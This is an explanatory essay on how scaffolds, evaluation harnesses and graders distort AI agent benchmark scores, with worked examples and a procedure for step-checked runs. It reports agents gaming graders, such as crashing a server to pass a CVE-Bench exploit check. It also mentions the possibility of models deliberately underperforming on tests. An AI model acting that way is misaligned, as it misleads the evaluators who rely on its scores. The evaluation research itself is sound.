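# Human-checked and fully automated evaluation of AI agents: telling model failures from scaffold failures

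## What goes into an agent's score

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act over many steps. The model only produces text. The program gives it instructions, carries out the actions it writes down, and returns the results so that it can continue. Companies now sell agents that write software, browse the web and deal with customers. Evaluators measure how good an agent is by giving it a set of tasks and reporting the fraction it completes. Developers use these scores to decide what to release, buyers use them to choose a model, and government institutes use them to estimate whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

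An agent's score depends on the model, the program around it, and the machinery that ran and marked the test, though people usually read it as a measure of the model alone. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that the surrounding program greatly affects scores in agent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported bugs in popular Python projects, changing only that program moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, as The Decoder reported from the group's figures. Differences that large can exceed the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which is often only a few points.

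### One run, step by step

In an example adapted from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix a login function that accepts an empty password. It has tools to read files, edit files and run tests.

The evaluation harness, the infrastructure that launches runs, acts first. Here it starts an isolated container with a fresh copy of the code, passes on the task instructions and begins recording. The environment consists of the container and everything in it that the agent can inspect or change.

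The next component is the scaffold, the program around the model. It builds a prompt from the task instructions, a list of the tools and the format for calling them, and sends it to the model. The model produces a few lines of reasoning and a request to read the login file. The scaffold then has to find the request in the model's text, check that it is well formed and permitted, and execute it. The environment returns the file's contents, and the scaffold appends them to the prompt for the model's second turn.

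The edit follows the same route. The model writes a corrected condition, and the scaffold applies it, which changes the file in the environment. The model then requests a test run, the scaffold starts the command, and the environment executes it. The output may run to thousands of lines, so the scaffold also controls how much of it goes into the next prompt. Suppose one test fails. The model gets the error message, writes another edit and requests the tests again, and this time they pass.

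When the model finally submits its code, the scaffold stops the loop. It would also have stopped at a limit on steps, time or cost. The evaluation harness sends the finished code to the grader, which runs its own tests, including one that tries to log in with an empty password, and records a pass or a fail. The verdict and the transcript remain afterwards. The transcript is the full record of the run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and their results.

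This loop has hardly changed since *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) illustrated it with an agent that had to summarise one text file, although a run today may take thousands of steps. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally. At step t, the scaffold builds a context cₜ from the goal and the observations so far, the model draws an output yₜ from a probability distribution that depends on cₜ, and the environment receives an action aₜ. The output yₜ is a proposal that may lead to one action, several, or none if the scaffold cannot parse it. The model learns about the environment and acts on it only through the scaffold, which also handles memory, retries, permissions and budgets.

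### What the parts are called

People use the word "harness" for two different things. Anthropic's guide separates the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the "agent harness (or scaffold)", which turns the model into an agent. *When Agents Fail* uses "harness" alone to mean the scaffold. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), splits the program around the model into a harness, the code that runs the loop, and a scaffold, the tools, memory and planning modules added to it. Using "scaffold" for the whole program around the model and "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that launches and records runs avoids most of the confusion.

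In real systems, the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's interface are not always separate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that benchmarks often come with their own scaffold and that model providers build tool calling into their interfaces. The model's instructions may therefore come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider at once, and reconstructing them afterward can take some work.

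A grader can be a test script, another language model or a person. A good grader checks the state of the environment and ignores the agent's account of it. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

Zhang and colleagues call a run a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can process, right or wrong. Some valid completions leave the task unsolved, and some runs crash after doing enough work to earn credit. Ignoring credit from crashed runs, an agent's success rate is the share of its runs that are valid completions multiplied by the success rate among those completions. An agent that completes 80% of its runs validly and solves 60% of those scores 48%. An agent that completes only 50% validly but solves 96% of those also scores 48%, so equal scores don't mean that two agents are equally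 able.

### How a capable attempt becomes a recorded failure

A model can cause an agent to fail even when it has the skill to complete the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents running on nine different models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, though a refusal is poor evidence of how well a model can hack.

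METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a clear example of a scaffold failure in its guidelines for evaluators. The agent's code formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off part of the task instructions. The model then works from incomplete instructions, but the grader marks its work against the full task.

Faults in the environment are often mundane. τ-bench Airline tests customer-service agents against a simulated airline, and in one of its tasks the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes the price but not the cabin. Kirgis and colleagues found this and similar defects in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. The others included ambiguous instructions and answer keys that contradicted the airline's written policy. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average chance of solving a task five times out of five, across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to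 40.0%. Part of the rise could come from the remaining tasks being easier, but the defects they list are real.

An evaluation harness can end a run that was going well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a setup for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that shut down any container as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. As many as 6% of tasks were failing on infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Giving each container up to three times the specified resources cut the error rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. The infrastructure errors therefore can't all be counted as lost successes. Scores climbed clearly when the limits were raised further, reaching 6 points above the strict setting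 with no limits. At that stage, the extra memory was letting agents use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, which made the test easier.

The grader also affects an agent's score. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the second score reflects both the repairs and the new scaffold, it is less clear how much of the increase came from fixing the grader. Kirgis and colleagues list a 17% underestimate from over-strict numerical checks alone, which leaves much of the increase to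 the other changes.

Problems of this kind are common even in widely used benchmarks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958). The faulty version therefore worked nearly as well for comparing agents, but it was misleading about what an agent could do. Repairs also do not remove every doubtful failure. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated time and memory for version 4.0, the remaining errors were largely refusals and runs that exceeded the limit on output length.

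### How a poor attempt becomes a recorded success

Software can also inflate an agent's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audits ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

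Two faults produced this result. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the answer, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's report of what it had done, but didn't compare the records with the true ones. When the researchers submitted invented records with a consistent report, they got 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same score as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy log got 0.648.

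The team then handed the decisions back to the model and graded the actual records. Eight models that had looked alike now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 down to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither change was enough alone. With the old scaffold, grading the actual records still gave every model the same score, because the scaffold was making the decisions. The zeros may not reflect bad decisions, since the new setup also requires the model to write out the whole cleaned record set, and a weak model may fail at that mechanical step whatever it decided.

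Sometimes the agent's own actions fool the grader. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched old transcripts for cases where a model exploited a gap in the scoring. In the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to exploit a particular security flaw. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic, and the grader counted this as a successful attack.

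### Three ways to evaluate

Most published scores come from automated end-to-end evaluation, in which the agent runs unattended and software grades only its final result. This is cheap enough to repeat over thousands of runs, and different teams can follow the same procedure. But it records only a pass or fail for each run, so a run that failed because the prompt was truncated looks the same as one in which the model answered wrongly.

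In a step-checked run, a person reviews each action before it takes effect, or carries it out for the model. Kinniment and colleagues partly used this method in 2023. Their overseers approved every browsing action, though they sometimes approved several routine commands together. When a browsing tool offered the agent a text field outside the visible part of the page, where typing would have failed, the overseer scrolled the page so that the typing worked. The agent still did not complete the task, and that failure is more informative than if the tool had stopped the run. An intervention is anything the person does that changes what happens next. Interventions can keep software faults out of the result, but they also mean the agent did not work alone.

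Reading transcripts after the run falls between human-checked and fully automated evaluation. The agent works unattended, and afterwards a person, or a language model whose judgements a person has checked, reads the transcript to find out what happened. Anthropic's engineers write that they do not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. A reader can discover, for example, that the scaffold cut off the instructions, but can't tell from the transcript what the model would have done with the full text. Finding that out requires fixing the fault and running the task again.

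All three depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, a better scaffold or further training to get a model to show what it can do. Evaluators who worry about misuse do this because someone who steals the model, or a determined user, might do it too, and a score from a badly prompted model would then understate the risk. In its guidelines, METR therefore advises evaluators to correct spurious failures, which are easy to fix and reflect no real limit of the model, before they settle on a score. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried out in a full evaluation.

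An evaluator therefore has to decide what a failed run shows about the model. In the login repair, the model may have written the wrong condition, or it may have written the right one in a new file at a path that the grader's tests never checked. An audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of fault. A company about to deploy that exact agent will be affected by its scaffold's faults and may want the score to include them, while someone estimating what the model could do if used more skilfully needs to exclude them.

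## Deciding what the score should describe

Before the first run, an evaluator has to decide whether the score should describe a model, a model with the help a skilled user could give it, or a finished product. Readers easily confuse these. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that people treat the same number as a property of the model when comparing papers, of the benchmark when tracking the field's progress, and of the agent when choosing what to deploy. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. A company that plans to use Claude Code needs the higher score, while someone comparing Opus 4.5 with a rival model that ran on the standardised scaffold needs the lower one.

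### What each kind of score is for

Testing a model as supplied means connecting it to the task through a plain, general interface, with no preparation for that task. The nonprofit ARC Prize does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. Its standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and does little more than give them the game and let them carry forward their own notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with this scaffold. Such scores are useful for comparing companies' models because nobody has tuned the scaffold to one of them. They are less useful to a buyer, who will rarely run a model with so little support.

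ARC Prize also tested Astra with OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise older material. The best score rose to 99.9%. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, also appeared to matter less. Across effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's features, although scores so close to the maximum leave little room for differences. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result under separate labels because, in its view, they measure different things.

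An elicited score describes what a model could do with a reasonable amount of further work. METR aims for this in its guidelines, where that work includes fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. One reason is the risk that a thief or a determined user would do the same work. Another is that a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the specific test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder. METR suggests that evaluators do some basic elicitation and then judge which of the remaining failures someone could easily fix, rather than do all the work an attacker might. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and another team can test this claim by trying to do so.

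Elicited scores inform safety decisions, where underestimating a model is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR extrapolated this measure aggressively over six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on statements from OpenAI about topics such as training and elicitation.

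The remaining option is to score the model and scaffold as one product. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much agents gain from packaged instructions called Skills, evaluates agents "as they are used" and reports a result for each pair of scaffold and model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise counts the scaffold as part of what an agent evaluation tests. When a company is choosing what to deploy, the pair is the right thing to evaluate. But the score applies only to that pair, and an update to either part can make it out of date.

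### Whether a model has a capability of its own

Anyone who describes what a model can do, rather than what an agent scored, assumes that the model keeps some ability when the scaffold changes. Part of the case for this assumption comes from linguistics and psychology, which separate competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction, which goes back to Noam Chomsky, to language models. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to use the format a test requires when answering a question about someone's mistaken belief. If the probabilities it gives to the possible continuations still show that it can tell the right answer from the wrong one, a score of zero would reflect its formatting.

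High scores can also mislead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how BERT, an early language model, handled tests of logical inference partly by treating a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. This shortcut can produce correct answers without logical inference.

Experiments also suggest that part of an agent's performance comes from its model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which one scaffold for software repair scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. METR (2026) instead kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, comparing its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the data, while Codex did so for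 GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This result fits the idea that a model's score levels off once its scaffold is good enough, and that the model determines that level. The evidence is limited because noisy data can hide a real difference, and METR described its versions of the two products as rough. Claude Code and Codex also usually have a user who checks in on the work, but METR's tasks have none. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user.

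The case against starts from the fact that nobody has observed an agent without a scaffold. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that "a raw model is not an agent". Even a very simple scaffold affects models differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly with ARC Prize's generic scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed a change in the same direction.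 The generic scaffold favoured models that cope well with losing their earlier reasoning, which is a narrower skill than playing unfamiliar games.

Scores may still depend on the scaffold as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant questions. He had predicted that the more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Its accuracy on those questions varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the scaffolds organised the work.

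Using a scaffold well is a skill. Zhang and colleagues argue in *When Agents Fail* that the same interface can be easy for one model and hard for another, and that a model's ability to work with a scaffold deserves its own evaluation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent's capability as two contributions, one from the model and one from the scaffold, and measures each by varying it separately. But if a scaffold suits one model and hinders another, part of the score depends on how the two work together and can't be credited to either alone.

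Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, further blurred the boundary between model and scaffold by asking models to write the scaffold. Each model built a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, used it to play five development games and revised all its code twice. Results across the 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, and they improved more on the development games than on games the researchers had held back. An evaluator who gives every model the same scaffold does not test the ability to build one. Whether that makes the comparison fairer depends on whether the model will have to build its own tools in practice.

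The hardest cases are those where a scaffold may be either revealing an ability or supplying it. At one extreme, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold with as much human intelligence built in as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games. We can learn very little about a model from that score. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a harder case, where a strong model writes a scaffold for a weaker one. The best of these scaffolds raise the weaker model's score in two ways. They force its answers into the correct format, which may reveal an ability it already had, and they exploit the structure of the task to solve parts of it in ordinary code, which takes over some of the reasoning.

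A difference between two scores can't show whether a component supplied an ability or helped the model use one it already had. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails after its memory is removed. The model might have lost something it needed to use an ability, so the failure doesn't show that the memory had the ability. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) therefore asks anyone who credits a component with an improvement to state what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

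Formal definitions of capability still depend on the evaluator's choices, but they make those choices easier to identify. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's intrinsic capability on a task as its probability of success when the evaluator supplies correct answers to the preceding steps. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of prompts stays clearly above a baseline. A capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training. Both definitions are usable once the evaluator has chosen which steps to supply or which prompts to try. "The model's own capability" is best understood as what the model does across a stated range of support, because if the range is unstated, two evaluators can agree on every result and still disagree about the model's ability.

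One way to choose the range is to allow only general help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, took this approach in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. METR's definition of a spurious failure similarly requires a fix that would work on nearly any set of tasks. Generality isn't enough, though, because the evaluator also has to know which decisions the test is about. A calculator is a general tool that is harmless in a test of financial planning, but it ruins a test of arithmetic because it does the arithmetic.

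### Checking that the model makes the decisions

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang and colleagues turn that requirement into a check. They write a score as S(m, c, j), the result when model m runs in scaffold c and grader j marks the work. A leaderboard varies only the model, keeping the same scaffold and grader, and presents the differences in score as differences between models.

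To test that reading, the evaluator lists the decisions the benchmark is said to measure, D_claimed, and the decisions the scaffold leaves to the model, D_model. A claim about the model's capability makes sense only if D_model includes every decision in D_claimed (D_claimed ⊆ D_model). If a decision is missing from D_model, the evaluator can return it to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

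Suppose the login repair from earlier is meant to measure debugging. D_claimed might contain finding the faulty file, choosing the correction, running the tests and deciding when to stop. If the scaffold runs the tests after every edit and submits the code as soon as they pass, the model no longer decides when to test or when to stop. The score can still show whether the model found and corrected the fault, but not whether it would have noticed a bad correction on its own.

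For the decision to help distinguish models, they must also sometimes choose differently, and at least two of the choices must lead to different results on average. In symbols, Var(A) > 0 for the action A, and E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂] for some pair of actions, where Y is the outcome. If every model always retries a failed request, more runs won't help tell them apart.

If the scaffold makes every decision that affects the result, any two models that fill in its blanks equally well get the same score, and no reanalysis of the leaderboard can reveal a difference between them. If the grader also looks only at the form of the submission and the agent's report about itself, the score doesn't reflect the quality of the work either.

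The positive proposition rests on the assumptions that the model makes all of those decisions and that the grader always gives better work a higher score. If so, when two models face the same data and faults, a difference in their scores reflects a difference in what they did. But that difference in behaviour may have little to do with the skill the test is named after.

### ComtradeBench before and after its repair

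ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark, fails this check because its original scaffold made all five decisions the benchmark was meant to test, from retrying failed requests to submitting the result. That is why a script could score within a point of Kimi and Claude.

Not every model tied. Over all ten tasks, GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 89.3, so the leaderboard placed GPT-5 below a script. Most of the variation came from one task, in which the service became less reliable as the agent made progress. The team traced an earlier 21-point gap on that task to the scaffold, a single random seed, and a slow reasoning model hitting a step limit.

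The grader could not distinguish invented records from correct ones, and relying on the agent's report made its scoring worse. It scored correct records 0.398 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the report contradicted them.

The team defined three levels of scaffolding to find out how much the scaffold was hiding. L0 is the original setup, in which the model fills in a few blanks, such as which query to run. At L1, the scaffold handles the pages and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault. At L2, the model makes all the decisions and writes out the cleaned records for submission.

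In the repair experiment, the team ran seven models at two scaffolding levels, L0 and L2, on a task with duplicated records, using five random seeds for each model and level. They graded every run twice, once with the original grader and once by comparing the submission with the true records. The second grade is an F₁ score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits no false records but finds only 70% of the true ones scores 0.824.

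At L0, all seven models submitted identical files. Each got 0.987 from the original grader and 1.000 against the true records, so a better grader had nothing to distinguish. The marks differed only at L2:

| Model at L2 | Against the true records | From the original grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
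| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

The original grader separated the models here, but its scores were inaccurate. It gave GPT-5 0.768 for perfect records and Llama 0.523 even though Llama submitted no correct records. Only L2 combined with the true records shows which models did the work. Four models still tie at 1.000 under that combination because all four did the task perfectly.

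The team then ran eight models at L2 on five tasks, with ten seeds for each task. The models' averages ranged from 0.974 down to zero. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average and never scored below 0.824. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, and GPT-4o averaged 0.805.

GPT-5 and Haiku have nearly the same average score, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5 failed completely once, while Haiku's lowest score was 0.787. The team treats this as a difference in reliability. One failure in 50 runs is weak evidence for that, especially since Haiku ran at temperature zero, which makes a model's output more repeatable, and GPT-5 did not allow that setting.

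GPT-4o's failures on the duplicates task have a clearer explanation. The team ran the task 30 times, and GPT-4o solved it 14 times. In every run it began by asking for page 0, although the pages start at 1, and the service rejected the request with a message that wrongly suggested trying again. In the successful runs GPT-4o switched to page 1 after three or four rejections, while in the others it repeated the same request, gave up and submitted an empty file. Whenever it obtained the records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. The score therefore reflected a real difference in behaviour, as the positive proposition requires, but the difference was in recovering from a misleading error message.

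### Where the check runs out

Giving the model more decisions can also give it more routine work. At L2, it has to copy out every cleaned record, an ability ComtradeBench never claimed to measure. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, so its score of zero is weak evidence of how it handles faults. The condition D_claimed ⊆ D_model doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit what else the model is responsible for.

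When a task has too many records, no model can copy them all within its output budget. One task had 750 records of about 54 tokens each, which required roughly 40,000 tokens of output, but the models were limited to 6,000 or 12,000. No model could have scored above 0.46 on it, and the highest score was 0.127. The team left this task out of the averages.

L1 was supposed to separate bad decisions from failed copying, since the scaffold does the copying at that level. In 120 runs, however, no model skipped a request, and all of them ended up with about the same share of the records. The models were free to skip requests but had no reason to in this test.

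The evidence also comes from one artificial kind of data work, on a benchmark that some of the same researchers had built. They haven't yet transferred decisions from scaffold to model on anyone else's benchmark. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, they ran three models in its four scaffolds. The same model's average score differed by as much as 0.267 between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with only 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, none of the differences they tested was statistically significant, and rerunning one combination changed its score by 0.133.

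τ-bench's grader did better. It checks the final state of the database, and it gave zero when the researchers corrupted one of the changes that an agent had made. It has a smaller weakness, which is that 5 of the 115 retail tasks count as solved if the agent does nothing. The team concludes that τ-bench scores describe the performance of a model and scaffold together. It would accept a claim about the model alone only if the grader responds to the quality of the work, the model makes the decisions being scored, and the runs can be reproduced.

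An evaluator who wants to describe a product can let the scaffold make the decisions. If a company planned to use ComtradeBench's original scaffold, it could learn from the tie at L0 that any of the seven models would do for the duplicates task, and that a script might too. Even then, the company would need a grader that checks the records, because the original grader would have passed a product that invented them.

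## Running attempts with a person checking each step

The ComtradeBench team knew which faults to remove before it reran the models. Evaluators often don't know this in advance, but they can instead have a person follow each run and repair the software's faults as they occur. This makes the most sense for long tasks, where a scaffold that rarely fails at any one step can still spoil a large share of the runs.

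### How small faults add up

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each one. Its chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Now suppose the scaffold also has a 1% chance of ruining the run at each step, for instance by cutting off part of a file that the model needs. The success rate drops to (0.99 × 0.99)⁵⁰, or 36.6%, even though the model has not changed.

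If a model errs at rate e per step and its scaffold fails at rate f per step, the success rate on a task of n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ × (1 − f)ⁿ. The second factor is the share of runs with no scaffold fault.

A model with half the error rate would score 77.8% in a faultless scaffold and 47.1% in the faulty one. Its lead over the first model would shrink from 17.3 percentage points to 10.5. The faulty scaffold multiplies both models' scores by 0.605, so their ratio stays the same, but the smaller difference takes more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the usual sample-size formula gives about 110 runs of each model with the faultless scaffold and about 340 with the faulty one.

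A person who only repaired scaffold faults, and repaired all of them, would bring the weaker model's score back to 60.5% and the better model's back to 77.8%. But if that person also prevented half of the weaker model's own mistakes, its score would rise to 77.8%, making it look as good as the better model working alone. Most of the step-checking procedure exists to prevent the person's help from inflating scores in this way.

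### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that every fault is fatal, that faults occur independently of each other and of the model's mistakes, and that both models encounter them equally often. The table below shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. Model A makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps and model B in 0.5%.

| Scaffold faults over 50 steps | Model A | Model B | B's lead in points |
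|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 |
| 1% per step, always fatal | 36.6% | 47.1% | 10.5 |
| 1% per step, and both models recover from half | 47.1% | 60.6% | 13.5 |
| As many faults, but all in a fifth of the runs | 48.4% | 62.3% | 13.9 |
| 1% per step for A, 1.5% for B | 36.6% | 36.6% | 0 |
| 1% per step for A, 2% for B | 36.6% | 28.3% | −8.3 |

Recovery and clustering both reduce the damage. Unequal fault rates are much worse, because they can reverse the ranking. A scaffold developed with model A may misread model B's tool calls more often, and an extra half a percentage point of faults per step is enough to cancel B's advantage. Running more attempts doesn't correct the ranking, because it reduces random error but not this bias.

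The better model may also recover better from faults, which would widen its lead. Part of its score would then reflect how well it copes with bad software, as happened when GPT-4o received a misleading error message in ComtradeBench. Whether a person should repair such a fault depends on whether the score is meant to include that skill.

Real faults often break the independence assumption. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. A content filter reacts to particular text, so the failures it causes will cluster in certain tasks.

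The same study suggests that agents often miss their chances to recover. Of 95 failed runs that a language model annotated, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. But the researchers looked only at failures, so we can't tell from their figures how often agents recover and succeed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk as a baseline, but in 2026 he concluded that the risk probably falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it rises. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success rate against task length usually can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Repeated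 runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's older data, these runs were evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times.

This dispute matters more for extrapolating from 50 steps to 500 than for estimating the loss caused by the scaffold. If scaffold faults are fatal and independent of the model's mistakes, they multiply every score by the share of runs left intact, whether they come early or late. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed, a description that also fits the calculation above.

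### The procedure

Before the first run, the evaluator writes rules for when and how the person checking the steps may intervene, how many attempts the model gets, and what counts as failing a step. The rules should be clear enough that a second person could apply them to the same run and make the same choices.

During the run, the person compares the model's raw output with the action the scaffold extracted from it. If the two match and the action is safe, the person allows it, even if it looks unwise. The person then checks that the model receives the result the tool produced.

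In the login repair, suppose the model calls a tool to read the login file, and the scaffold returns the first 100 lines without indicating that the file is longer. If the tool's description says it returns the whole file, the person supplies the rest and logs a repair. If the description says the tool returns 100 lines at a time, the model should have requested the rest, and the person does nothing. A few steps later, the model writes a condition that still accepts an empty password. The person sees the mistake but has to let the edit through, because finding the mistake is part of the model's task.

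One way to judge a repair is to ask whether the person would also make it for a useless action. When METR's overseer scrolled a web page so that the agent could type into a field, the repair would have worked whatever the agent typed. Correcting a wrong file name is different because the person has to work out which file the model should open, and that may be the decision the test is meant to measure.

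Rules for the common situations could look like this:

| Situation | What the person does | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold garbles a valid request | Runs the request as the model wrote it | Scaffold repair |
| The model asks for a tool that does not exist | Returns the normal error message | Model error |
| The model makes a poor but permitted choice | Lets it run | None |
| The model refuses the task | Records the refusal, or overrides it with fixed wording if the rules allow | Refusal, and any override |
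| The action could harm someone outside the test | Blocks it, or simulates the result from a script | Safety intervention |
| The rules do not cover the case | Pauses the run, decides, and adds a rule | Exception |

Each log entry should give the step number, the model's original output, and what the person did and why. This lets someone else recalculate the results without the runs that needed help, or estimate how the agent would have done alone.

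The limit on attempts per step affects the score. A model with a 20% chance of getting a step right on each independent attempt passes that step 67% of the time with five attempts and 89% with ten. Without a set limit, testers who allow more retries will report higher scores for the same model.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a failed step, preferably using an observable criterion such as a recurring error or a time limit. Otherwise testers may give up sooner on a model they expect to fail. After a failure, the tester can either end the run or supply the correct result and let the model continue. Ending the run shows how far the agent gets by itself. Supplying the result lets the evaluation cover later steps, but the run no longer shows whether the agent could have finished the task by itself.

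### METR's 2023 autonomy evaluation

Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. Each task came with written instructions for setting up the environment, simulating the outside world and grading. A person graded each result as complete, partially complete or not complete.

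The agents were meant to work without help, and overseers usually intervened for one of three reasons. The first was to correct faults in the tools. For example, when a command would have crashed the browsing tool, the overseer returned a message that the browsing task had failed, as a properly written tool would have done. The agent still had to deal with the failure, but the run could continue.

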